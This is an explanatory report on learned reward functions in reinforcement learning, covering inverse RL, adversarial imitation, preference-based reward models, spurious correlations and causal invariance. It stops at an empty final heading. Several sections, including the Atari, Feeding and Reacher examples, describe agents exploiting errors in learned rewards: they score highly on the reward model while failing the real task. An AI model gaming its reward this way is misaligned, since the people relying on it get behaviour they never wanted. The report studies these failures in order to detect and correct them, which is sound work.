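# Spurious correlations in learned reward functions, and causal invariance as a way to make rewards transfer

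## What is a learned reward function, and what is it expected to do in a new environment?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. Engineers can write this rule by hand or have a program infer it from data, such as recordings of an expert at work or people's judgements about which of two attempts went better. A rule inferred from data is called a learned reward function. Inferring it from an expert's demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

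A learned reward function can come to depend on features that accompany good behaviour in the training data but don't make it good. An agent trained on such a reward may do well in the environment the data came from and badly when that environment changes. One proposed remedy, causal invariance, is to collect data from several sources and let the reward use only features whose relation to good behaviour is the same in all of them.

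### States, actions, dynamics and reward

An agent's task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function r(s, a) that scores taking action a in state s. Its dynamics give the probability p(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The states, actions and dynamics make up the environment in which the agent acts. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected total discounted reward.

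Suppose a small robot moves on a three-by-three grid of floor squares. The state is the square it stands on, and the actions are up, down, left and right. It starts in the bottom left corner and gets a reward of 1 on entering the top right corner, where the run ends. If every move succeeds, the shortest routes take four moves. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a four-move route has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a six-move route has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so an optimal policy takes a shortest route. If the floor is then waxed so that the robot sometimes slides, or a wall is put up between two squares, the dynamics change and the best policy may change too, but "1 for reaching the corner" still describes the task.

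### Why learn a reward at all

A task on a grid of nine squares doesn't need a learned reward, but the rewards for many other tasks are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensors. A simple rule that roughly captures the aim often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. For driving, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) notes that it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should weigh one desirable thing against another. People who can't state those weights still reveal something about them when they drive.

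Behavioural cloning skips the reward and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that it tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, because a small mistake carries the agent into states unlike those in the recordings, where it makes further mistakes. The more important objection for this report is that cloning ties a policy to its training dynamics, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to new ones, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a robot that has memorised "up, up, right, right" gets stuck if someone builds a wall across that route.

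Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes their argument for it, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Ng and Russell also identified the main obstacle, which is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration but gives no information about the task. Their claim about transfer applies to the reward that defines the task. A learned reward transfers only to the extent that it captures the task and leaves out the circumstances of the demonstrations.

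### Maximum-entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with the ambiguity by treating IRL as fitting a probability distribution. It describes each state by a list of numerical features f(s). The state's reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(s), and the learner has to find the weights θ. A path ζ through the environment has total reward θ·f(ζ), where f(ζ) is the sum of the feature values of the states along the path.

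Abbeel and Ng had already proposed that the learner's average feature counts should equal the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, equal counts guarantee equal performance. But many distributions over paths have the same average counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that shows no preference among paths beyond what the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

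P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72. An expert's occasional poor choice is therefore improbable under the model without being impossible.

The maximum-entropy model compares whole paths, which affects the probabilities it assigns. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that divides probability junction by junction gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each, even though all three are equally good.

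Fitting the model means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The slope of the log-likelihood, which tells the learner which way to move each weight, turns out to be very simple:

gradient = expert's average feature counts − model's expected feature counts.

The procedure starts with initial weights, computes how often the model would visit each state, compares the counts, and adjusts the weights, repeating these steps until the difference is gone. Listing every path would take far too long, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the visit frequencies with a backward pass through the states followed by a forward pass.

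Suppose the robot has two equally long routes to its corner, and one crosses a muddy square. The expert takes the dry route nine times in ten. The only feature is the number of muddy squares on the route, and its weight starts at zero. At that weight, the model gives each route a probability of one half, for an average of 0.5 muddy squares per trip, compared with the expert's 0.1. The gradient is −0.4, so the weight falls. It settles at ln(1/9), about −2.2, where the model also takes the muddy route one time in ten. The calculation uses only the counts, so the expert's reason for avoiding the mud has no effect on the weight.

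Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. This is decent evidence that the learned weights predict how people drive, but it doesn't test transfer, because the test trips came from the same drivers and roads.

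When outcomes are uncertain, the path formula also needs the transition probabilities, which the 2008 version handles only approximately. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, measures the randomness in the agent's choice of action at each state, but not the environment's own randomness. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

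### How a discriminator supplies a reward

Z(θ) is a sum over every possible path, which nobody can compute for a walking robot with continuous joint angles. Many IRL algorithms also have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Adversarial methods avoid both problems by training the reward and the policy against each other.

Ho and Ermon's version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), repeats three steps. The current policy runs in the environment and generates state-action pairs. A classifier, the discriminator D(s, a), trains to tell these pairs from the expert's. An update then shifts the policy towards pairs that the discriminator would classify as the expert's. Ho and Ermon train D to output high values for the learner and train the policy to minimise log D. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025)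 also describes the opposite labelling, with 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner, which the formulas below use. With a perfect discriminator, and apart from an entropy term, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the learner's and the expert's distributions of visited state-action pairs.

GAIL works well for learning a policy but is poorly suited to learning a reward. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can't distinguish them and outputs 0.5 for every state and action, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A constant output is useless as a reward. For the same reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as IRL. Researchers still sometimes use GAIL's discriminator as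 a reward, and Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) include it among their baselines in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. This presumably works only because training stops before the discriminator's output becomes constant.

Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the reward into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

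The training program knows the policy π and plugs in its value, so it only has to learn f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives f(s, a) − log π(a | s), which is the learned score plus a bonus for acting randomly. At the optimum, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but here that forces exp f(s, a) to equal the expert's probability of taking action a in state s, so f retains the information about the expert's behavior.

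The learned function f is the *advantage* rather than the task's reward. It measures how much better an action is than what the expert usually achieves from that state. The advantage depends on the dynamics of the training environment, so Fu and colleagues split f into a reward part g and a correction γh(s′) − h(s), and keep only g. They prove that g can recover the true reward if both depend only on the state and the dynamics meet further conditions.

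### Learning from comparisons

A reward function can also be learned from people's comparisons, which helps with tasks they can judge but not demonstrate, such as making a robot do a backflip. For such tasks, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. They converted the answers into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from pairwise choices. If the learned reward adds up to R₁ over the first clip and R₂ over the second, the model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predicted chance depends only on the difference between the totals, as with Elo ratings in chess. A difference of 2.2 in total reward gives a chance of about 90%, and adding the same constant to both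 totals changes nothing. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual loop, in which the agent collects behaviour, a person or program compares samples of it, the reward is refitted and the policy trains on the new reward. A reward function learned this way is usually called a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry form as the standard one for language models, where people compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. In robotics, *PrefMoE* (2026) still starts from the same formula.

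### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift means that the data a system is used on follow a different distribution from the data it learned from. In a Markov decision process, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability of the action under the policy and the probability of the next state under the dynamics. Each of these factors can change separately.

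If the nine-square robot starts in another corner, only the first factor changes. The robot may cross squares that the expert never visited, but each move has the same effect as before. Waxing the floor or building a wall changes the dynamics, and can make the expert's route slow or impossible. Repainting the floor leaves the squares and moves unchanged but changes how each square looks to the robot's camera, so a reward that takes the camera's picture as input may now give the same square a different score. Papers do not all define "dynamics" the same way. Villin and colleagues include the distribution of starting states, while the narrower and more common usage covers only the transition probabilities.

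Researchers usually test whether a learned reward is as portable as Ng and Russell hoped by changing the environment's dynamics. They learn a reward in the original environment, change the dynamics, train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, and score that policy by the true reward. Reusing the old policy would test the policy instead of the reward. Scoring by the learned reward would be even worse, because behaviour encouraged by a mistaken reward also scores highly under it. Since the scoring requires a known true reward, these experiments nearly always take place in simulation, with the true reward hidden from the learner until the end.

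Fu and colleagues ran two tests of this sort. In the first, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze by going around the left side of a wall, and then the wall was moved so that only the right side was open. New policies trained on rewards that depended on both state and action took the old, blocked route. Only those trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In the second test, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run, and then two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3, while the policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant, reused unchanged, scored −58.8.

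Training on the true reward with the same disabled ant gave 315.5. This third number is needed to interpret the others, because a low score on its own could mean either that the reward was wrong or that the disabled ant is hard to control. Villin and colleagues include the same comparison in their definition of transfer. Let π₁ be the best policy for the true reward under the new dynamics, and π₂ the best policy for the learned reward under the same dynamics. The loss is V(π₁) − V(π₂), where V is the value under the true reward, including a bonus for randomness in the policy. They then take the largest loss over a set of dynamics, so a reward that transfers to nine environments but fails badly in the tenth still has a high loss.

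Ovinnikov and colleagues test milder changes. They add random noise to the body masses, joint ranges, motor ranges and ground friction of simulated robots, then retrain them. The robots keep all their legs and the task stays much the same, so a good result shows that the learned reward still works after moderate physical changes. The maze and ant tests involve larger changes.

### Settings and interventions

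Causal invariance requires training data in distinguishable groups, called settings here, each with a common source. If ten experts demonstrate on the same nine squares, there are ten settings but only one environment. Much of the literature on invariance also calls a group of data an "environment", which is confusing in reinforcement learning because the word already means the world the agent acts in. Ovinnikov and colleagues list three ways settings can arise: the demonstrations come from different dynamics, they begin from different distributions of starting states, or the experts share a goal but have different additional preferences.

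They borrow the structural causal model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to specify what may differ between settings and what must stay fixed. In such a model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. For the robot, one of these functions would be next square = F(current square, chosen move, slip). Arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. An intervention replaces one or more of the functions and leaves the rest unchanged. Waxing the floor, for example, is an intervention that changes F but not the rule by which the robot chooses its moves.

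Ovinnikov and colleagues treat the experts' differing preferences in the same way, as interventions on the process that produces the trajectories, and assume that what counts as good performance is the same for every expert. Their invariance penalty relies on that assumption, which cannot be confirmed from the recordings alone, because two experts who take different routes may have the same goal and different habits, or may have different goals.

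## How does a learned reward come to depend on features that do not matter?

Reward learning picks up any feature that correlates with good behaviour in the demonstrations, whether or not it is part of the task. An irrelevant feature can enter the reward because it correlates with a relevant one, because there are too few demonstrations to rule it out, because the data come from experts with different habits, or because it makes the expert easy for a discriminator to recognise. Researchers first described the problem in policies that copy an expert's actions, and much of the evidence still concerns policies rather than rewards.

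### Causal confusion in imitation learning

The name "causal confusion" comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In its main illustration, two identical networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network can predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on, but on the road the light comes on only after the car brakes, so this rule never starts the braking. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it has to base its braking on the pedestrian in front of the car.

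*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains the mistake with two probabilities. The probability that the driver is braking, given that the light is on, is very high. The probability that the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand, written P(brake | do(light on)), is the same as the low overall probability of braking. Cloning estimates the first probability, but a policy that chooses its own actions requires the second.

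De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the input in five tasks, keeping the networks and demonstrations the same. The tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and playing three Atari games. With the extra input, the policies either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. In the hill task, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two inputs that caused that action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Ranking the inputs by how well they predict the expert's action would therefore have put the irrelevant one second.

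*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) introduced the name "copycat problem" for this version, in which a policy learns to repeat its last action. Other versions followed, and in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still call the family a "standing hazard" of imitation learning because each version has needed its own fix. They also cite a paper that instead blames covariate shift, meaning that the policy's own errors carry it into states missing from the recordings. The two explanations are hard to separate because a wrong cue usually causes failures only once the policy leaves the recorded states.

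Guo and colleagues add a case that no amount of data can fix. A large robot model proposes an action, a human operator sometimes overrides it, and a small network learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the proposed one. If the small network also receives the proposed action as input, it can copy that action to produce the subtracted term. It then has to learn the operator's whole action from the camera images, which is what the large model was meant to do. They prove that this is equivalent to behavioural cloning for any training set. They solve the problem by leaving the proposed action out of the input.

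### A distractor in a reward function

The same thing happens in inverse reinforcement learning. In the muddy-route example, the weight on muddy squares settled at about −2.2. Suppose every muddy square is also brown, and the learner has a second feature that counts brown squares. The gap between the expert's average count and the model's is then the same for both features, so if both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and each settles at about −1.1.

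The reward fits the demonstrations as well as before, but it now deducts 1.1 for a clean square that has been painted brown. Any two weights that add up to −2.2 fit equally well, so how much of that total went to colour depended only on where the weights started. Demonstrations on a floor with some clean brown squares would make it possible to tell the two weights apart.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons, where reward models rely on distractors that accompany the preferred trajectories but are not the reason they were preferred.

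### Too few demonstrations

A feature with no connection to the task can still match the data by chance. Suppose a learner has five good runs and five bad ones, and 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each set by a coin toss. The chance that a given feature separates the good runs from the bad ones perfectly, in either direction, is 2 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. On average, about two of the 1,000 will do so. With ten good and ten bad runs, the expected number falls to about 0.002. Camera images offer far more than 1,000 features, and demonstrations are hard to collect, so robotics is often closer to the first case.

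*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the state, and only some of them matter to any one user. If the user guides the arm around the laptop, the robot could infer that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or move in curves. The method adds a penalty when the reward changes with inputs that a language model has marked as irrelevant. Without masking, a maximum-entropy learner that received the same instructions needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to rank trajectories equally well in simulation. This is a fair measure of how much irrelevant inputs hurt learning when data are scarce, and it suggests that more demonstrations do help with this kind of error.

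### Pooling experts with different habits

More data does not help if it repeats the same imbalance. Open X-Embodiment contains over a million episodes of robot recordings from many sources. Yet Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that policies trained on it still rely on irrelevant cues such as the camera's viewpoint. They attribute this to each source having its own small set of viewpoints and tasks. Viewpoint and task may be unrelated within one source, but in the combined data the viewpoint reveals the source, which narrows down the possible tasks.

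For two sources of equal size that share no viewpoints and no tasks, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of this link as

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the sources, measured in bits of entropy, and the result runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other). If each source has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has two equally common viewpoints and two equally common tasks, C is 4 and the link is still 0.5, although viewpoint and task are independent within each source. In a test on a real robot, they fine-tuned a policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

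With pooled experts, the reward itself can absorb the imbalance. Suppose three routes to the robot's corner are equally good, and three groups of experts each have a favourite. The pooled data contain 40 demonstrations of route A, 10 of route B and 1 of route C. Let the learner give each route its own reward: r(A), r(B) and r(C). Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(reward), and the best fit makes the model's probabilities equal to the observed shares. So

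exp(r(A)) / exp(r(B)) = 40 / 10, which gives r(A) − r(B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

exp(r(A)) / exp(r(C)) = 40 / 1, which gives r(A) − r(C) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69.

| Route | Demonstrations | Share of the pooled data | Learned reward, relative to A | True reward, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 19.6% | −1.39 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2.0% | −3.69 | 0 |

The learner calculates correctly, but it wrongly assumes that the 51 runs are independent choices by one kind of expert. If they were, the fitted rewards would explain them far better than equal rewards, since they make this sequence of choices about 200 billion times as probable. But if each group always takes its own route, the ratio of 40 to 10 to 1 only reflects how many runs each group recorded. Ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions would give the same gaps between the rewards.

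The group sizes of 40, 10 and 1 come from the text of a paper by Ovinnikov and colleagues, which describes a grid experiment. Their figure caption lists 400, 25 and 3 instead, which would widen the gaps to 2.77 and 4.89. Their invariance penalty is meant to remove such gaps by keeping the groups separate during training.

### The causal graph of a transition

Ovinnikov and colleagues explain these errors with a causal graph of a single step. The graph contains the state, the action, the next state and an optimality label, which is 1 if the step is expert-quality. The probability that the label is 1 is proportional to exp(r(s, a)), so learning the reward means learning what the label depends on. The graph also contains a setting index, which identifies the step's group of data, and a hidden variable that may vary with the setting, such as an expert's taste or the slipperiness of the floor.

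Once the learner knows the state and the action, the setting should give no further information about the label, because whether an action is good in a given state does not depend on who takes it. A spurious correlation appears when some other path through the graph carries information from the setting to the label. Causal inference has two terms for how such a path opens.

A *collider* is a variable with two separate causes, so two arrows meet at it in a causal graph. The causes may be unrelated, but they become related once you know the collider's value. Suppose a lawn can get wet only from rain or from a sprinkler, and the sprinkler runs on a timer regardless of the weather. If the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler must have been on.

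A *backdoor path* connects two variables through a common cause, so they move together even though neither affects the other. For example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and the number of people swimming. Knowing the common cause closes the path, so among days of the same temperature, ice cream sales no longer help predict swimming.

Both occur when a reward takes only states as input and not the action. The next state is a collider, since it depends on the robot's move and on the floor. The move is a common cause of the next state and the label. Together they form the path

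setting → next state ← action → label.

Suppose that moving up is the good move, moving right is not, and the robot chooses each half the time. On a dry floor every move succeeds. On a waxed floor the robot ends up above or to the right with equal probability, whatever it chose. Among the steps that ended in the square above, the robot chose the good move every time on the dry floor but only half the time on the waxed floor. Once the next state is known, the floor therefore gives information about the label (whether the move was good), even though the robot chose its moves in the same way on both floors. In an equal mixture of the two, 75% of the steps that ended above were good moves, which is wrong for both floors. If the learner also knows the action, the floor gives no further information about the label.

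Different assumptions explain the apparent conflict between this result and the maze and ant experiments of Fu and colleagues, in which state-only rewards transferred best. Fu and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the state, so there is no arrow from the action to the label, and the path above doesn't exist.

Pooling creates *selection bias*, in which the way examples enter a dataset distorts the relations among them. Ovinnikov and colleagues divide the features of a step into causal ones, which make it good, and non-causal ones, and treat the non-causal features as a collider on a path between the setting and the label. In the three-route example, "this square lies on route A" is a non-causal feature. Squares on route A are common in the data because the largest group prefers that route, and every recorded step is labeled "expert". A learner that uses the feature therefore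 treats the group's taste in routes as part of what makes its driving good.

Another graph from Ovinnikov and colleagues is less convincing. It reverses an arrow so that the optimality of one step causes the next state, which again makes the next state a collider. But the optimality label is a mathematical device that doesn't affect how the robot moves, and they themselves describe this direction as wrong. The graph is best read as a warning about what happens if a learner assumes the wrong causal order.

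### When the discriminator has an easier cue

A discriminator can use any difference between the expert's behaviour and the learner's, relevant or not. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, compare this to an image classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator rewarded by such a classifier might end up pointing the camera at grass or sand, with no animal in the picture.

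Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) point out in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a learner is easy to distinguish from the expert while its movements are still clumsy. As it comes to move like the expert, the relevant features become less useful for telling the two apart. The discriminator, which supplies the reward, then relies more on irrelevant features, so the reward gets worse as the policy improves.

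In their clearest experiment, Żołna and colleagues used 100 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to lift a red block. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200, but its score fell to about 30 when they added two blocks that were irrelevant to the task. The discriminator had memorised the 100 starting arrangements of the blocks in the demonstrations, so it could identify the expert before the arm moved. It even classified new human demonstrations as the learner's work. GAIL did much better when the learner's training runs started from the same 100 arrangements, which made this cue useless. Because only the cue's usefulness had changed, this is strong evidence that the cue caused the low score. The researchers' own method, which stops the discriminator from telling the opening frames apart, scored about 180 with the extra blocks present.

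De Haan and colleagues had found the opposite in the hopping task, where GAIL learned equally well with and without the previous action in its input. This is probably because the learner produces its own previous actions and so can learn to match the expert's, whereas it cannot control where the blocks start.

### Which differences are habit?

We can remove the effects of habit from a reward only if we know which differences between experts come from habit. If all the experts share one goal, as Ovinnikov and colleagues assume, and the three routes are equally good, then a preference for one route comes from habit, and so does the number of runs each group recorded.

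Other differences contain information about the task. In Hwang and colleagues' mug experiments, one user wants the mug kept away from the laptop and another wants it close to the table. The robot has to learn these differences, and the simulated users have 242 distinct sets of preferences. A reward restricted to what all the users agree on would leave out most of their preferences. Differences in the dynamics experts work under can also be informative. An expert who keeps away from a staircase only when the floor is waxed shows that falling is bad, which experts on a dry floor would have no reason to show.

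An expert may also know something that the recordings leave out. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driver who hears other cars' horns while a drone films the traffic from above without sound. The driver's best action depends on the horn, and by following it the driver always gets the full reward of 1. Because the film leaves out the horn, the driver sometimes accelerates and sometimes doesn't in situations that look identical, and gets the full reward either way. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can then treat the action as irrelevant to the reward, and the resulting policy scores 0.5.

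The pooled counts can't distinguish these cases, because a ratio of 40 to 10 could come from two groups with fixed habits or from one group that finds route A better. Separate records for each group give some evidence. If every group chose A four times as often as B, habit would be a less likely explanation, but still possible, because whole populations can share a habit, such as driving on the same side of the road.

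## Why does a policy trained on such a reward fail, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

Training data only show what to reward in the states that appear in the expert demonstrations or compared trajectories. Everywhere else, the learned reward is an extrapolation. Reinforcement learning leads the policy into these other states because it tries out new behaviour and keeps whatever scores well. If the learned reward is too high in some of them, the policy tends to end up there. More test data from the same source won't reveal the problem, since they leave out the same states.

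### How training finds the errors

A learned reward can be right on average and still mislead a policy. Suppose 1,000 states outside the data all have a true reward of 0, and the learned reward adds a random error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be about 3.2 on average. If the real goal is worth 2 and the learned reward gives it exactly that value, a policy that can reach all these states will still score higher in one whose true reward is 0.

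*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a similar failure in an Atari experiment. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also reports that, in a wide range of environments, training on an imperfect reward past a certain point often lowers the true score. The paper proposes stopping training early, which limits the damage but does not correct the reward.

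A change in the dynamics can also make a harmless error harmful. In the three-route example, the learned rewards were 0 for route A, −1.39 for B and −3.69 for C, although all three routes were equally good. In the original environment, a policy that always takes route A still gets the full true reward. Now suppose roadworks delay route A and reduce its true reward by 1 unit, so that B and C become the best routes. Even if A's learned reward also drops by 1 unit, to −1, it is still higher than B's −1.39. A new policy therefore still takes route A and loses 1 unit on every trip. It would switch to B only if the delay reduced A's reward by more than 1.39.

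This reward would have passed both of the usual tests. It predicts how often held-out demonstrations from the same groups take each route, and a policy trained on it in the original environment gets a perfect score. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give a simpler example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns the order A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A while it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

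### High accuracy, low success

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how far test accuracy and performance can diverge in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

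A program generated the training trajectories by running a good policy with varying amounts of random action, and the true reward decided which of each pair was better. The datasets ranged from 780 comparisons to 52,326. Tien and colleagues tested each learned reward on 1,770 comparisons between trajectories it had not seen, then trained a new policy on it for a million steps. These are the results with the largest dataset:

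| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor reinforcement learning could have explained the low success rates, so Tien and colleagues also scored both policies by the learned reward. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The order was the same in the other two tasks. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in optimising the learned reward, but that reward ranked the worse behaviour higher.

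To see the error in Feeding in a simplified form, let x be the distance in centimetres from the spoon to the mouth, negative once the spoon has gone past. The true reward for position is −|x|. In most training trajectories the spoon is in front of the face, where x is positive and −x equals −|x|. The learned reward was closer to −x. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is −10 but −x is +10, so the policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

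In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the size of the action, but the learned reward also received irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds. The learned reward rose slightly with joint speed. This hardly affects the ranking of ordinary trajectories, but a policy can make the effect large by turning the joints very fast. The trained arm folded up and spun. The learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but its training data contained no arms spinning that fast.

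Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance in Reacher, and the more of them Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the arm did. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, because the learner's mistake there was to misjudge the effect of a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In Itch Scratching, more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a scratching movement.

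Wrong labels made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues drew some labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which made just under 3% of them wrong. Enlarging the dataset then lowered the policy's performance. Rewards trained on more data had a higher validation accuracy (99.5% versus 98.5%) but led to worse policies, so validation accuracy would not have identified the better reward.

Larger networks weren't a reliable remedy either. They gave steady improvement only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance rose at first as the networks grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse.

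Leaving out relevant inputs also caused failures. In the Feeding task, a reward learned without information about the food led the robot to bring the spoon close to the mouth while spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward fed the patient using the same limited inputs, so the missing information mattered more for learning the reward than for doing the task.

These 2022 results come from small networks, simulated labels and comparisons collected once, before the policy trained. Tien and colleagues suggest that collecting comparisons repeatedly during training may help, since people could then correct the reward where the policy exploits it. Later experiments showed that this kind of training can produce a good policy but a poor reward function.

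### Retraining from scratch

Training a new policy on the finished reward is a useful test even when the environment stays the same. Researchers usually report only the score of the policy trained alongside the reward, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* found that this score can hide a poor reward.

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. As the original policies trained for longer, they got better, but the new policies got worse.

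This is probably because a policy that has trained for longer produces mostly good clips for people to compare, so the reward is learned from few examples of the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with. The clips support this explanation, since those from an 8-million-step run were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run were spread more widely. But the effect doesn't occur in every environment, as it didn't appear in a simple ten-by-ten grid.

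A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward by staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes gave high scores there by mistake. Some new policies trained on these scores earned almost none of the true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging reduces errors that are independent. In the 1,000-state calculation, it would cut the largest error from about 3.2 to about 1.4, which is less than the goal's 2. It wouldn't remove an error that all five networks share. In Feeding, they would probably share one if they had all trained on spoons coming from the front.

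Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL's state-only reward in a version of Fu and colleagues' maze. The policy trained alongside this reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished reward scored −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 after the wall moved. New policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons did much better, scoring −5.57 and −5.04 in the same two settings. Fu and colleagues had reported that AIRL's state-only reward transferred well in their maze, so its success there may depend on details of the training.

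Retraining is the test closest to the reward's intended use, but it takes a lot of compute, and a low score can also result from poor reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues check for this by scoring both policies with the learned reward. If the worse policy scores higher, the reward is at fault. A high score after retraining is harder to interpret because it applies only to the environments tested. The three-route reward would pass in the original environment, and would pass again if a wall closed route A, since B and C are equally good. It would fail only if route A stayed open and became slightly worse.

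### Measuring the distance between two rewards

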